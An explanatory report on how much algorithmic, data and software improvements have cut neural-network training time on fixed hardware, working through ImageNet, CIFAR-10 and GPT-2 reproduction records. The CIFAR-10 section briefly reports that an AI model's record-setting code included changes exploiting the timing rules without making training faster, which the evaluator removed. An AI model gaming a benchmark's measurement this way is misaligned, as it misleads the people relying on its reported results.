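# How far deep learning has cut training time on existing hardware, and what this implies for AI progress

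## What training time depends on, and how efficiency is measured

Deep learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. The program is a neural network, a long sequence of multiplications and additions whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training. Training on a large dataset used to take days or weeks, and reaching the same result can now take hours or minutes. Part of the reduction comes from using faster chips and more of them at once. The rest comes from better algorithms, data and software, which would have shortened training on the old machines too. Separating the two requires a formula for training time and a measure of efficiency that doesn't depend on the chips.

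### The training loop

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, trains on text that software has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Its parameters start out random. In the forward pass, the network takes in a stretch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The computer then calculates the loss, which measures how bad the predictions were. For language models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the network from the loss to find how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter were increased slightly. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch of text.

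Training the original 2017 Transformer, the network design that modern language models build on, took 300,000 repetitions of this loop, with 25,000 tokens in each batch. These figures come from a worked example in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI training. Researchers judge the trained network by its loss on held-out text, which they did not use in training.

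People sometimes call AI "self-refining", which can mean two things. It can describe the loop above, in which the network's errors drive the corrections and nobody adjusts parameters by hand. It can also describe AI systems that do AI research, finding better training methods that produce stronger systems, which then find still better methods. A newsletter post from Epoch AI discusses this second loop under the name "software intelligence explosion" and describes it as plausible but uncertain. Only the second loop bears on training time. A network of fixed size needs about as much arithmetic for its last training token as for its first, so the arithmetic per token falls only when a person or an AI system changes the method.

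Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining, usually the largest, runs the training loop over a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes the pretrained model for particular tasks, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. That figure predates reasoning models, for which post-training matters much more. In its newsletter post, Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training computation to work out a trend, which is why most efficiency estimates cover only pretraining.

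### The time formula

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. FLOP count work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed, though chip makers often write the speed as "FLOPS". If a run needs *C* FLOP, and *N* chips each have a peak speed of *P* FLOP/s, of which the run actually uses a share *U*, then the wall-clock time in seconds is

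*T* = *C* / (*N* × *P* × *U*)

For a language model, *C* is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes twice that, 4 FLOP, because the computer has to find how the loss responds to both the parameters and the inputs of each layer. Updating the parameters adds little, since it happens only once per large batch. The rule is a heuristic, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* lists cases where a more careful count differs. The table that turns tokens into numbers has parameters but does no arithmetic, while the computation for attention (the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another) grows with the length of the passage. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token, only the active part counts.

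It is easy to get a chip's peak speed wrong by a factor of two. For the H100, a data-centre chip used in many published training runs, NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. According to a footnote in its data sheet, that figure is "with sparsity", a feature that doubles the speed when the network's numbers follow a certain pattern of zeros. Ordinary training multiplies dense tables of numbers, so its peak is half that, about 989 trillion or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s.

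No run reaches even the dense peak. Chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and some calculations are hard to split among a chip's many cores. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilization of large distributed runs. It also uses the time formula in reverse to estimate the computation behind models whose developers report only chips and days. For the image model ImageGPT, about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip at an assumed 30% utilization come to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Assuming 50% would raise the estimate to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, so such estimates are quite uncertain.

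### A 45-minute run

In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy published instructions for training a copy of the smallest GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The copy has 124 million parameters and trains on 10 billion tokens of web text. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) puts the training time at 90 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. On eight H100s, the A100's successor, the same run takes 45 minutes, according to a project description reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. That time became the baseline for a contest to train the model faster. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the run's final loss as 3.28, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 27 equally likely next tokens.

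The formula gives the recorded training time if utilization is 35%. The computation is 6 × 124 million × 10 billion, or about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. At 35% utilization, eight H100s deliver 8 × 0.989 × 10^15 × 0.35, or about 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 2,690 seconds, just under 45 minutes. The 35% was chosen to match the recorded time rather than measured, but it is within Epoch AI's usual range.

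NVIDIA (2022) lists a dense peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s for the A100, which gives a utilization of about 55% by the same calculation. The H100s had 3.2 times the peak speed but only halved the training time, so comparing peak speeds would have overstated how much the new hardware helped. The reason may be memory, since the H100 moves data in and out of its memory only about twice as fast as the A100.

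A developer could cut the 45 minutes to about 22 in several ways. A better method might reach the same loss with half the computation, say by training on 5 billion well-chosen tokens instead of 10 billion. Better software might run the eight chips at 70% of their peak instead of 35%. The developer could also use sixteen chips. Each of these changes halves *T*, but sixteen chips running for 22 minutes use the same six chip-hours as eight running for 45, so efficiency hasn't improved. Only a lower *C* or a higher *U* reaches the same loss sooner on the same eight chips, so only those changes count as gains on existing hardware.

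Adding chips also shortens training by less as runs grow, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging data. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models a three-month run and finds that data movement begins to reduce utilization significantly above about 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the largest run at the time. Above that scale, doubling *N* lowers *U*, so training time falls by less than half.

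Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so raising it could shorten the 45-minute run to about 16 minutes at best. The H100's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is double its 16-bit peak, so a developer who can move part of the calculation to 8-bit without spoiling the result also raises *P* without buying new hardware. That counts as a gain on existing hardware, even though the formula treats *P* as a property of the chip.

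### Holding the result fixed

Clock times from different years are hard to compare because both the chips and the methods change. Researchers therefore fix a result and count the FLOP needed to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) argued for this measure over the more common practice of reporting higher scores. Scores come in different units, and equal steps are not equally hard. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy, for example, is much harder than going from 89% to 94%. A reduction in the computation needed for a fixed result can at least be stated in the same terms for every task. But a FLOP count captures only *C*, so it excludes gains from better utilization and lower-precision arithmetic, as Hernandez and Brown acknowledge.

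Davidson and colleagues turned the idea into a unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained the old way with computation *C* gets a certain score, and adding the improvement at the same *C* raises that score. If the old way would have needed an estimated computation *C′* to reach the higher score, the gain is *C′*/*C*. One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, whose training took about 20 times as much computation, so the gain on those benchmarks is more than 20.

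Davidson and colleagues stress that this does not make Toolformer as useful overall as a model with 20 times the training computation, since a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic. Some gains also require more computation after training. Having a second model pick the best of 100 candidate answers gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce. A compute-equivalent gain shortens a training run only if the improvement is to the training itself and the developer accepts the same performance as before. A gain of 2 then halves *C*, and also halves *T* if utilization does not fall.

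*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) writes this same ratio as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method needs computation *C*/*f*(*C*) to match the old method with computation *C*. This notation allows for scale-dependent gains, which change with the amount of computation, so a factor measured on a small run may not hold for a large one.

Effective compute is the actual training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. If a new method is four times as efficient as the reference, a run of 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP has an effective compute of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, because the reference method would have needed that much for the same result. This measure lets hardware and software growth be multiplied into one number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines growth of about 4.5 times a year in the raw computation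 of notable frontier runs with an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year, and arrives at growth of over 10 times a year in effective compute.

### Halving times and yearly factors

Some researchers report progress as a halving time, the number of months it takes for the computation needed to reach a fixed result to fall by half, and others as a yearly factor. A halving time of *h* months means 12/*h* halvings in a year, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/*h*).

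| Halving time (months) | Factor per year | Factor over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 23 |
| 6 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 64 | about 262,000 |

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models between 2012 and 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found a halving time of about 8 months. Their 95% confidence interval was roughly 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of between 5.3 and 1.8 times per year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by a factor of about 4 per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* converts his guess to a halving time of 6 months and treats it as nearly the same as Ho and colleagues'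 8. That is fair for a single year, but over three years the cumulative gains differ by almost a factor of three.

The 2-month figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which analyzes models from 2023 to 2025 (60 and 64 differ only by rounding). The weighted average across capability levels was 60× per year, and the median was 16×. The author expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

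The analysis measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the computation needed to reach a capability falls after some model has first reached it. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is also a catch-up figure. Unlike the first developers, later ones know that the capability is attainable and can train on text that the earlier model generates. It is harder to measure how much improved methods advance the most capable models, because that depends on what the old methods would have achieved with today's computation. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in actual computation by a 25-fold efficiency gain to estimate that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. They called the estimate speculative because nobody had scaled up the methods of 2012 to check it.

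## Image recognition: reaching the 2012 AlexNet result with less computation

The 2012 methods that Hernandez and Brown referred to were those of AlexNet, a neural network that names the main object in a photograph. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with 60 million parameters, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The photographs came from ImageNet, a labelled collection also used for a yearly contest. The team's winning entry averaged the predictions of seven similar networks. The correct category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Training one network required about 90 passes over the images, which took five to six days on two GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards with 3 GB of memory each.

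To train with less computation, Krizhevsky and colleagues had already replaced the usual smooth function inside each unit of the network with one that sets negative values to zero. In a small test network, this cut the number of training steps needed to reach a given error by a factor of six. They still expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

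Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or about half a trillion FLOP/s on each of its two GPUs over five and a half days. An H100 at 35% utilization delivers about 350 trillion FLOP/s, so one could do the same arithmetic in about 23 minutes. A network this small might not keep an H100 that busy, but faster hardware alone would still eliminate most of the training time.

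### Counting the FLOP

To measure the improvement in methods alone, Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet from open-source code and used the accuracy it reached as their target. It reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the correct category was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of held-out images. This is slightly lower than the 81.8% that a single AlexNet scored in 2012, partly because Krizhevsky and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over ten crops of each image.

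They then trained more than a dozen later networks from scratch, mostly with the settings suggested in the example code of PyTorch, a deep learning library, and recorded how many passes over the images each network needed to reach the target. Multiplying the passes by the number of images and the operations per image gives the training computation. They got the figures for EfficientNet, the most efficient network in the comparison, from its developers instead of training it themselves.

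| Network | Passes over the images | Billion operations per image (forward pass) | Training computation (10^15 FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44 |

The totals include the backward pass, which triples the operations per image. AlexNet's total is a little over half of Erdil and Besiroglu's figure, probably because the software counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. Counting this way doesn't affect the ratios.

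GoogLeNet used more operations per image than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes through the training data, while ShuffleNet's savings came mostly from using fewer operations per image. EfficientNet needed half as many operations per image as AlexNet and 22 times fewer passes, reducing the total computation by a factor of 44. Over the seven years between AlexNet and EfficientNet, the computation needed halved every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown calculated that Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

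Hernandez and Brown credit several design changes. Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside the network during training, which keeps learning stable. Residual connections let a layer's input skip past it, and sparser layers leave out many of the multiplications. Shrinking ResNet-50, a popular network from 2015, to suit this modest target also made it 2.1 times as efficient. But they did not remove the changes one at a time from the best networks, so we can't tell from their data how much each contributed.

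The factor of 44 depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30. Many of the later networks at first reached the target at the 31st pass, when the training schedule suddenly cut the size of each parameter update. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, which often raised a network's measured efficiency by 2 to 4 times while hardly changing its final accuracy. But they did little to tune the newer networks for this early target, so the true gain could be larger.

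The count also excludes the computation used to find the better method. EfficientNet's developers used an automated search over possible designs, but Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run. The count stops once a network reaches 79.1% accuracy. A better design may go on to much higher accuracy, which AlexNet could not have reached with a few more passes through the training data, but the factor of 44 does not reflect that advantage. It also leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems, since the measurement starts with AlexNet.

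Hernandez and Brown made a rougher check with a harder target, ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. The computation needed to reach it fell tenfold in about four years, halving every 17 months. The rate for image recognition therefore seems fairly steady across those two accuracy levels, but it doesn't carry over to other tasks. Progress was much faster in machine translation, where they estimated a 61-fold reduction in three years, or a halving every 6 months.

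### A statistical estimate of nine months

Erdil and Besiroglu did not retrain anything. They collected the published accuracy, estimated training computation and dataset size of 124 vision models and fitted an equation to them:

*accuracy* ≈ *σ*(*C*) × *σ*(*D*)

Here *σ* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. *C* stands for effective compute and *D* for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale, so a shortage of either holds accuracy down. Each depends on the publication year as well as on the actual amount used. For compute, the fitted equation is

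*C* = 0.889 + 0.159 × (*year* − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(*compute*)

with *compute* measured relative to AlexNet's. One year of progress therefore raises *C* as much as an increase of 0.159/0.154, or about 1.03, in the natural logarithm of compute. That corresponds to 2.8 times as much computation and a halving time of about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data, which gave an average of 8.95 months and a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. Ho and colleagues later arrived at a similar figure for language models.

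The equation has a matching year term for data, but it was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the new methods mainly let developers do more with a given amount of computation, and there is no clear sign that they reduced the number of images needed. Methods mattered most in the early years. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that they account for 71% of the accuracy gain from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a descendant of ResNet, but only 25% of the gain from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later model that used far more computation and data.

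Over seven years, a halving time of 8.95 months would compound to a gain of about 670, compared with the 44 that Hernandez and Brown measured. Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the gap. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, which early methods can reach with a modest increase in computation, whereas they might need an almost unlimited amount to match the best current models. Their own figures suggest that this explains little. They calculate a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% top-1 accuracy (counting only the single best guess) and 6.7 months for 80%. It falls drastically only near the best accuracy then achieved, to 0.67 months for a target of 88%. Hernandez and Brown's halving times at two accuracy levels also differ by just a month.

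Their other explanation is that old networks benefit from modern software when retrained. But faster software shortens the run without changing the number of operations, so it would affect a FLOP estimate only if someone had calculated it from chip-hours. Retraining can also favour an old network by giving it better starting parameters. Hernandez and Brown believed their AlexNet code did this, which would make AlexNet look more efficient than it was in 2012 and the progress since then look smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu avoided this bias by excluding retrained models. Chance may account for much of the remaining difference, since 16 months lies well inside their interval.

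### Record times and the number of chips

The FLOP needed for a fixed accuracy fell gradually, but record training times fell much faster. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in one hour using 256 P100 chips. The same training had taken 29 hours on eight P100s.

It was difficult to keep so many chips busy without losing accuracy. Each chip handles its own share of a batch, so Goyal and colleagues enlarged the batch from 256 images to 8,192. This meant 32 times fewer parameter updates in each pass through the training data. To compensate, they made each update 32 times larger, but built up to that size over the first five passes, because large updates disrupt a network that is still changing rapidly. With these adjustments, the accuracy matched the small-batch run's.

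In the time formula, *N* rose by a factor of 32 and *T* fell by a factor of 29. The new training technique made it possible to use the extra chips but didn't reduce the amount of computation, so utilization must have dropped to about 90% of its earlier level. A few months later, *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) reported a time of 15 minutes on 1,024 P100s, a quarter of the time on four times as many chips, though with slightly lower accuracy than the one-hour run.

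DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford University researchers launched in late 2017, gave entrants more freedom. They had to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as quickly as possible, and could change the network, the numerical precision and the image size (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*). fast.ai, an organisation that teaches deep learning, did it in just under three hours for about $25 on eight V100s, the generation after the P100 (Howard, 2018, *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*). In August 2018, insideHPC's *Fast.AI Achieves Record ImageNet performance with NVIDIA V100 Tensor Core GPUs* reported a fast.ai time of 18 minutes on 128 V100s. According to the Stanford DAWN results table, Huawei's cloud division cut this to 2 minutes 43 seconds in May 2019, also with 128 V100s, spread over 16 machines.

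| Run | Chips | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point of Goyal and colleagues | 8 P100 | 29 h | 232 |
| Goyal and colleagues, June 2017 | 256 P100 | 1 h | 256 |
| *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, November 2017 | 1,024 P100 | 15 min | 256 |
| fast.ai, April 2018 | 8 V100 | 2 h 57 min | 24 |
| fast.ai, August 2018 | 128 V100 | 18 min | 38 |
| Huawei, May 2019 | 128 V100 | 2 min 43 s | 5.8 |

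The runs in the last two rows used the same number and type of chips, so the 6.6-fold reduction in time must come from less computation or better utilization. That is a gain on existing chips, although part of it may be due to the fast InfiniBand links between Huawei's machines. By contrast, fast.ai's move from 8 to 128 chips cut the time tenfold but used 60% more chip-hours.

Alibaba set the final record in March 2020, reaching the target in 2 minutes 38 seconds on 16 cloud machines. That same month, it took 21 minutes 38 seconds on one machine of the same type. The 16 machines were only 8.2 times as fast as one, so utilization roughly halved. Coleman and colleagues had already found that runs spread over many machines could spend more than half their time on communication.

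The contest's first ImageNet entry, from October 2017, took more than ten days on eight K80s, an older chip, so the final record was about 5,600 times faster. By April 2018, fast.ai had already cut the time by a factor of 82 with eight V100s. Both newer chips and better methods contributed, but the contest results don't show how much each did. If Alibaba's machines each had eight V100s, as that type normally does, software and methods made training another 8.2 times faster on the same chips, and using 16 machines contributed the final factor of 8.2.

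Some of these times also depended partly on luck. When Coleman and colleagues repeated fast.ai's eight-chip run five times, it reached the target accuracy in four, and a version on four machines reached it in only three.

### CIFAR-10 on one chip

DAWNBench's second image task avoids the complications of using many chips. The task is to classify pictures from CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels on each side, into ten categories with 94% accuracy. In the Stanford DAWN results, the time on one chip fell from over two and a half hours on a P100 in October 2017 to 6 minutes 45 seconds on a V100 the following April. David Page, of the company Myrtle, then reached the target in 79 seconds on one V100. Lambda's *ResNet9* says this improved FLOP efficiency more than 16-fold, but it compares Page's run with a fast.ai run that used eight V100s inefficiently. Compared with fast.ai's time on a single V100,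 the gain was about fivefold.

Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, set the record on an A100 GPU. One of his changes was to alternate between each training image and its mirror image, where developers commonly choose between the two at random. His code collection, *cifar10 airbench*, later cut the time to 2.59 seconds.

In the same collection, most of the speedup for a harder target of 96% comes from using less computation. Standard training takes 7 minutes and 32.3 × 10^15 FLOP on an A100, while Jordan's fastest method takes 27.3 seconds and 3.1 × 10^15 FLOP. Time falls by a factor of 15 and computation by a factor of 10, so better utilization accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Based on the A100's dense peak throughput, utilization rises from roughly 25% to 36%.

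The fastest published time appears to be 1.828 seconds, also on one A100. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fulcrum gave three AI models the previous record-holding code, which took 1.98 seconds, and asked them to speed it up. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 failed, but Claude Fable 5, a newer model from Anthropic, succeeded by training on pictures shrunk to 24 pixels a side, then 28, then at full size. Training took slightly more passes through the data, but the early passes needed much less computation. Fulcrum timed the result across 200 runs, after removing changes that exploited the timing rules without making training more efficient.

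The 1.98-second code came from Hiverge, a company that uses AI to discover algorithms, as one of its founders explains in Mindstone's *Algorithm Discovery with The Hive*. An AI system may therefore have helped to set the earlier record too, although Fulcrum describes it as a human record. Fable's idea of growing image sizes dates back to at least 2018, when fast.ai used it in its ImageNet entries, though according to Fulcrum nobody had used it in a public CIFAR-10 record.

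## GPT-2: from seven days of training to under three hours

The image contests compared runs at most a few years apart, but one comparison of language models spans seven years. It starts with the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times as many as the small version in the 45-minute run. In a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy wrote that OpenAI trained this model in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 AI chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip-hour. His own program, nanochat, trained a higher-scoring model in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73.

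The score, CORE, is an average over 22 tests, including ARC, a set of school science questions. On each test, random guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 1. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and the nanochat model scored 0.2585. Developers may choose any model size, training text and method, as long as the model beats GPT-2's score.

The 2019 run used 32 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, for a total of $43,008. That is 589 times the $73 cost of the recent run, a ratio Karpathy rounds to 600. Over seven years, the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, halving every nine months, and training time fell by a factor of 55 in total.

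The eight H100s probably had a lower peak speed than the 2019 machine. The $8 was Google's hourly price for a TPU v3 device, which held four chips, so Karpathy's 32 "chips" were probably 32 devices. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives a peak speed of about 420 trillion FLOP/s per device. That makes 1.34 × 10^16 FLOP/s for 32 devices, compared with 7.9 × 10^15 for eight H100s. If Karpathy did mean devices, nanochat finished training 55 times faster on a machine with about 60% of the peak speed.

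At equal peak speed, the training time would have fallen by a factor of about 94, or a factor of 1.9 a year. This part of the cost saving counts as a gain on existing hardware. The remaining factor of 6.3 comes from cheaper chips, since a dollar now rents 6.3 times as much peak speed.

### The leaderboard

Karpathy keeps a public leaderboard of how long eight H100s take to train a model that beats GPT-2's CORE score. The first four rows below come from the project's description, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025). The last row is the latest entry listed by RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, and its score comes from Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*.

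| Date (2026) | Hours | CORE | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | 0.2585 | Starting entry |
| 2 February | 2.91 | 0.2578 | 8-bit arithmetic and a larger model |
| 5 February | 2.76 | 0.2602 | Batches of 1 million tokens |
| 4 March | 2.02 | 0.2571 | A different dataset, NVIDIA's ClimbMix |
| 14 March | 1.65 | 0.2626 | Changes found by an AI agent |

At $3 per chip-hour, a 1.65-hour run costs about $40. The 2019 run cost nearly 1,100 times as much. CLS's *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*, a June 2026 post from the company Recursive, claims a better nanochat result but doesn't give the training time.

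When Karpathy released nanochat in October 2025, it needed about 12 hours of training on the same kind of machine to slightly outperform GPT-2, according to Willison (2025). Training therefore became about seven times faster in five months without new hardware.

Switching to ClimbMix cut the time by 27%, the largest reduction between any two rows of the table. A little of that may come from stopping closer to GPT-2's score, since the previous model beat it by 0.0037 and the first ClimbMix model by only 0.0006.

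### Splitting the factor of 600

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a rough breakdown of Karpathy's 600:

600 = 6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8

The factor of 6 is for cheaper hardware. Byrnes bases it on an Epoch AI estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, which compounds to about sixfold over seven years. This is close to the factor of 6.3 calculated from rental prices.

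He attributes the factor of 5 to better learning algorithms, such as Muon, a newer rule for updating the parameters. The factor of 2.5 is for what he calls optimizations, which fit the program to a particular chip and training setup so that less of the chip's speed is wasted.

The 8 is for better data. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text, WebText, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The January nanochat model was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages.

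Only the hardware factor is based on a measured trend. Byrnes offers the other three as one plausible way to reach 600 and says he did not check them in detail. He wanted to see whether the nanochat result could fit his broader view that learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself, have improved less than tenfold since 2018.

Karpathy puts the computation for the nanochat run at about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so by the time formula the H100s ran at roughly 46% of their dense peak. GPT-2's computation depends on how many passes OpenAI made through WebText, which it did not report. WebText's 40 gigabytes come to about 10.7 billion tokens, so each pass took about 10^20 FLOP.

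Gundlach quotes an entry in Epoch AI's database on how many passes GPT-2 made over its training data. One paper claims 20 or 100 passes, and another gives 12, citing GPT-2's authors. Epoch AI considers 12 the most credible single value but uses 20 as its average estimate. Gundlach uses 10.

Each choice gives a computation for the 2019 run, and the recorded 168 hours then give its utilization:

| Passes over WebText | GPT-2's computation (10^21 FLOP) | GPT-2's utilization | Gain from less computation | Gain from better utilization |
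|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 12% | 24 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 14% | 29 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 24% | 48 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 118% | – | – |

A hundred passes would have required more computation than the devices could do in a week, so that figure must be wrong if the recorded time and hardware are right. In the other rows, the gains from reduced computation and better use of the chips multiply to about 94, apart from rounding. If OpenAI made more passes, reduced computation accounts for more of the saving.

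Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40, and his factor for optimizations is 2.5. Those figures correspond to about 17 passes, so his breakdown is possible. But how he splits the 40 into 5 and 8 is still a guess, because better algorithms and better data both lower the FLOP count.

Utilization of 12% would be low even for 2019. A comment on Byrnes's post lists 30% for a run on a single V100 that year and 39% for Llama 4, which Meta trained in 2025 on 32,000 H100s. The commenter concludes that utilization in large training runs has changed by less than a factor of two. Another commenter notes that TPUs typically get closer to their peak speed than GPUs do. If GPT-2's run also reached 30%, OpenAI must have made about 25 passes, and better utilization would account for only a factor of 1.5.

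In all these cases, most of the gain comes from reduced computation. Gundlach mentions initial work by the researcher Parker Whitfill with a similar result. Whitfill studied the contest to train the smallest GPT-2 and found that changes that lowered the FLOP count produced larger gains than changes that did not, though the latter gains were still substantial.

### The 2024 replication

Gundlach's own breakdown uses an earlier run. In July 2024 Karpathy reproduced the largest GPT-2 with llm.c, a training program written in C and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its chips. The run took 24 hours on eight H100s, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* reports that the machine cost $28 an hour.

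Gundlach puts the cost of the 2019 run at $43,000 to $50,000. The upper figure is about 75 times the copy's cost of $672. He estimates that hardware had become ten times cheaper for the same peak speed and that the copy needed only a third of the FLOP. He credits the FLOP reduction to the FineWeb-Edu dataset and to avoiding GPT-2's repeated passes over the same text. Together, the two factors would reduce $50,000 to about $1,667, which is still 2.5 times what the copy actually cost.

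Gundlach puts this residual at roughly 2.25, between the 2.5 from his upper cost and the 2.1 from his lower one. He attributes it to better utilization and other improvements that do not change the FLOP count. He warns that the prices and the number of passes could be off by a factor of four, so the residual could range from negligible to fairly large.

However, the factor of 10 for hardware is too high because Gundlach uses the H100's advertised peak speed, which is twice its dense peak. The dense peak gives a factor of about 5.5, close to Byrnes's 6, and raises the residual to between 3.9 and 4.5.

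This correction also affects the estimate of the number of passes. Gundlach rejects estimates as high as 20 because they would push the residual below 1, which would mean that the 2019 run used its chips better than the 2024 run did. With the lower hardware factor, 20 passes leave a residual of about 2, which is reasonable.

### Why the totals range from 75 to 600

The 75-fold and 600-fold cost reductions are both measured from the same 2019 run, but the first ends in July 2024 and the second in January 2026. Between those dates, training time on eight H100s fell from 24 hours to 3.04 and the rental price fell from $28 to $24 an hour, which together cut the cost by another factor of 9. Multiplying 75 by 9 gives 675 instead of 600 because the 75-fold figure uses a starting cost of $50,000 and the 600-fold figure uses $43,000.

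At equal peak speed, training time fell about 12-fold between 2019 and July 2024, then another 8-fold in the next 18 months. The pace rose so sharply partly because Karpathy built the 2024 model as a copy of GPT-2, with the original number of parameters. The copy therefore left out many improvements that researchers had already found, whereas nanochat could use them all. The tests also differed. The 2024 comparison relied mainly on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, while nanochat had to beat GPT-2 on CORE.

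Gundlach estimates a gain of about 300-fold for the smallest GPT-2, not counting cheaper hardware. Karpathy's 2024 copy of this model matched the original's HellaSwag score with about a tenth of the training tokens, a tenfold gain. Contestants then trained a model to the copy's loss about 30 times faster, in 1.43 minutes instead of 45, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

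That is about three times the 94-fold gain for the largest GPT-2, probably in part because the baseline was less efficient. Gundlach assumes that OpenAI trained every size of GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens. A given amount of computation has a best balance between model size and training text, and 100 billion tokens is far too many for a model with 124 million parameters. Later developers could therefore save a lot of computation by using less text.

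Multiplying the two gains also assumes that the contest's fastest methods preserve the HellaSwag score. They may not, because the contest only requires reaching a certain loss.

### How much of the gain comes from better text

Karpathy's reproduction of the largest GPT-2 matched the original's HellaSwag score after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, compared with about 100 billion tokens for the original. Gundlach puts the gain in token efficiency at 3 to 4 times. However, the comparison puts WebText, the original's training data, at some disadvantage, because GPT-2 trained on the same text about ten times and later passes usually improve a model less than the first. The reproduction trained on fresh text throughout.

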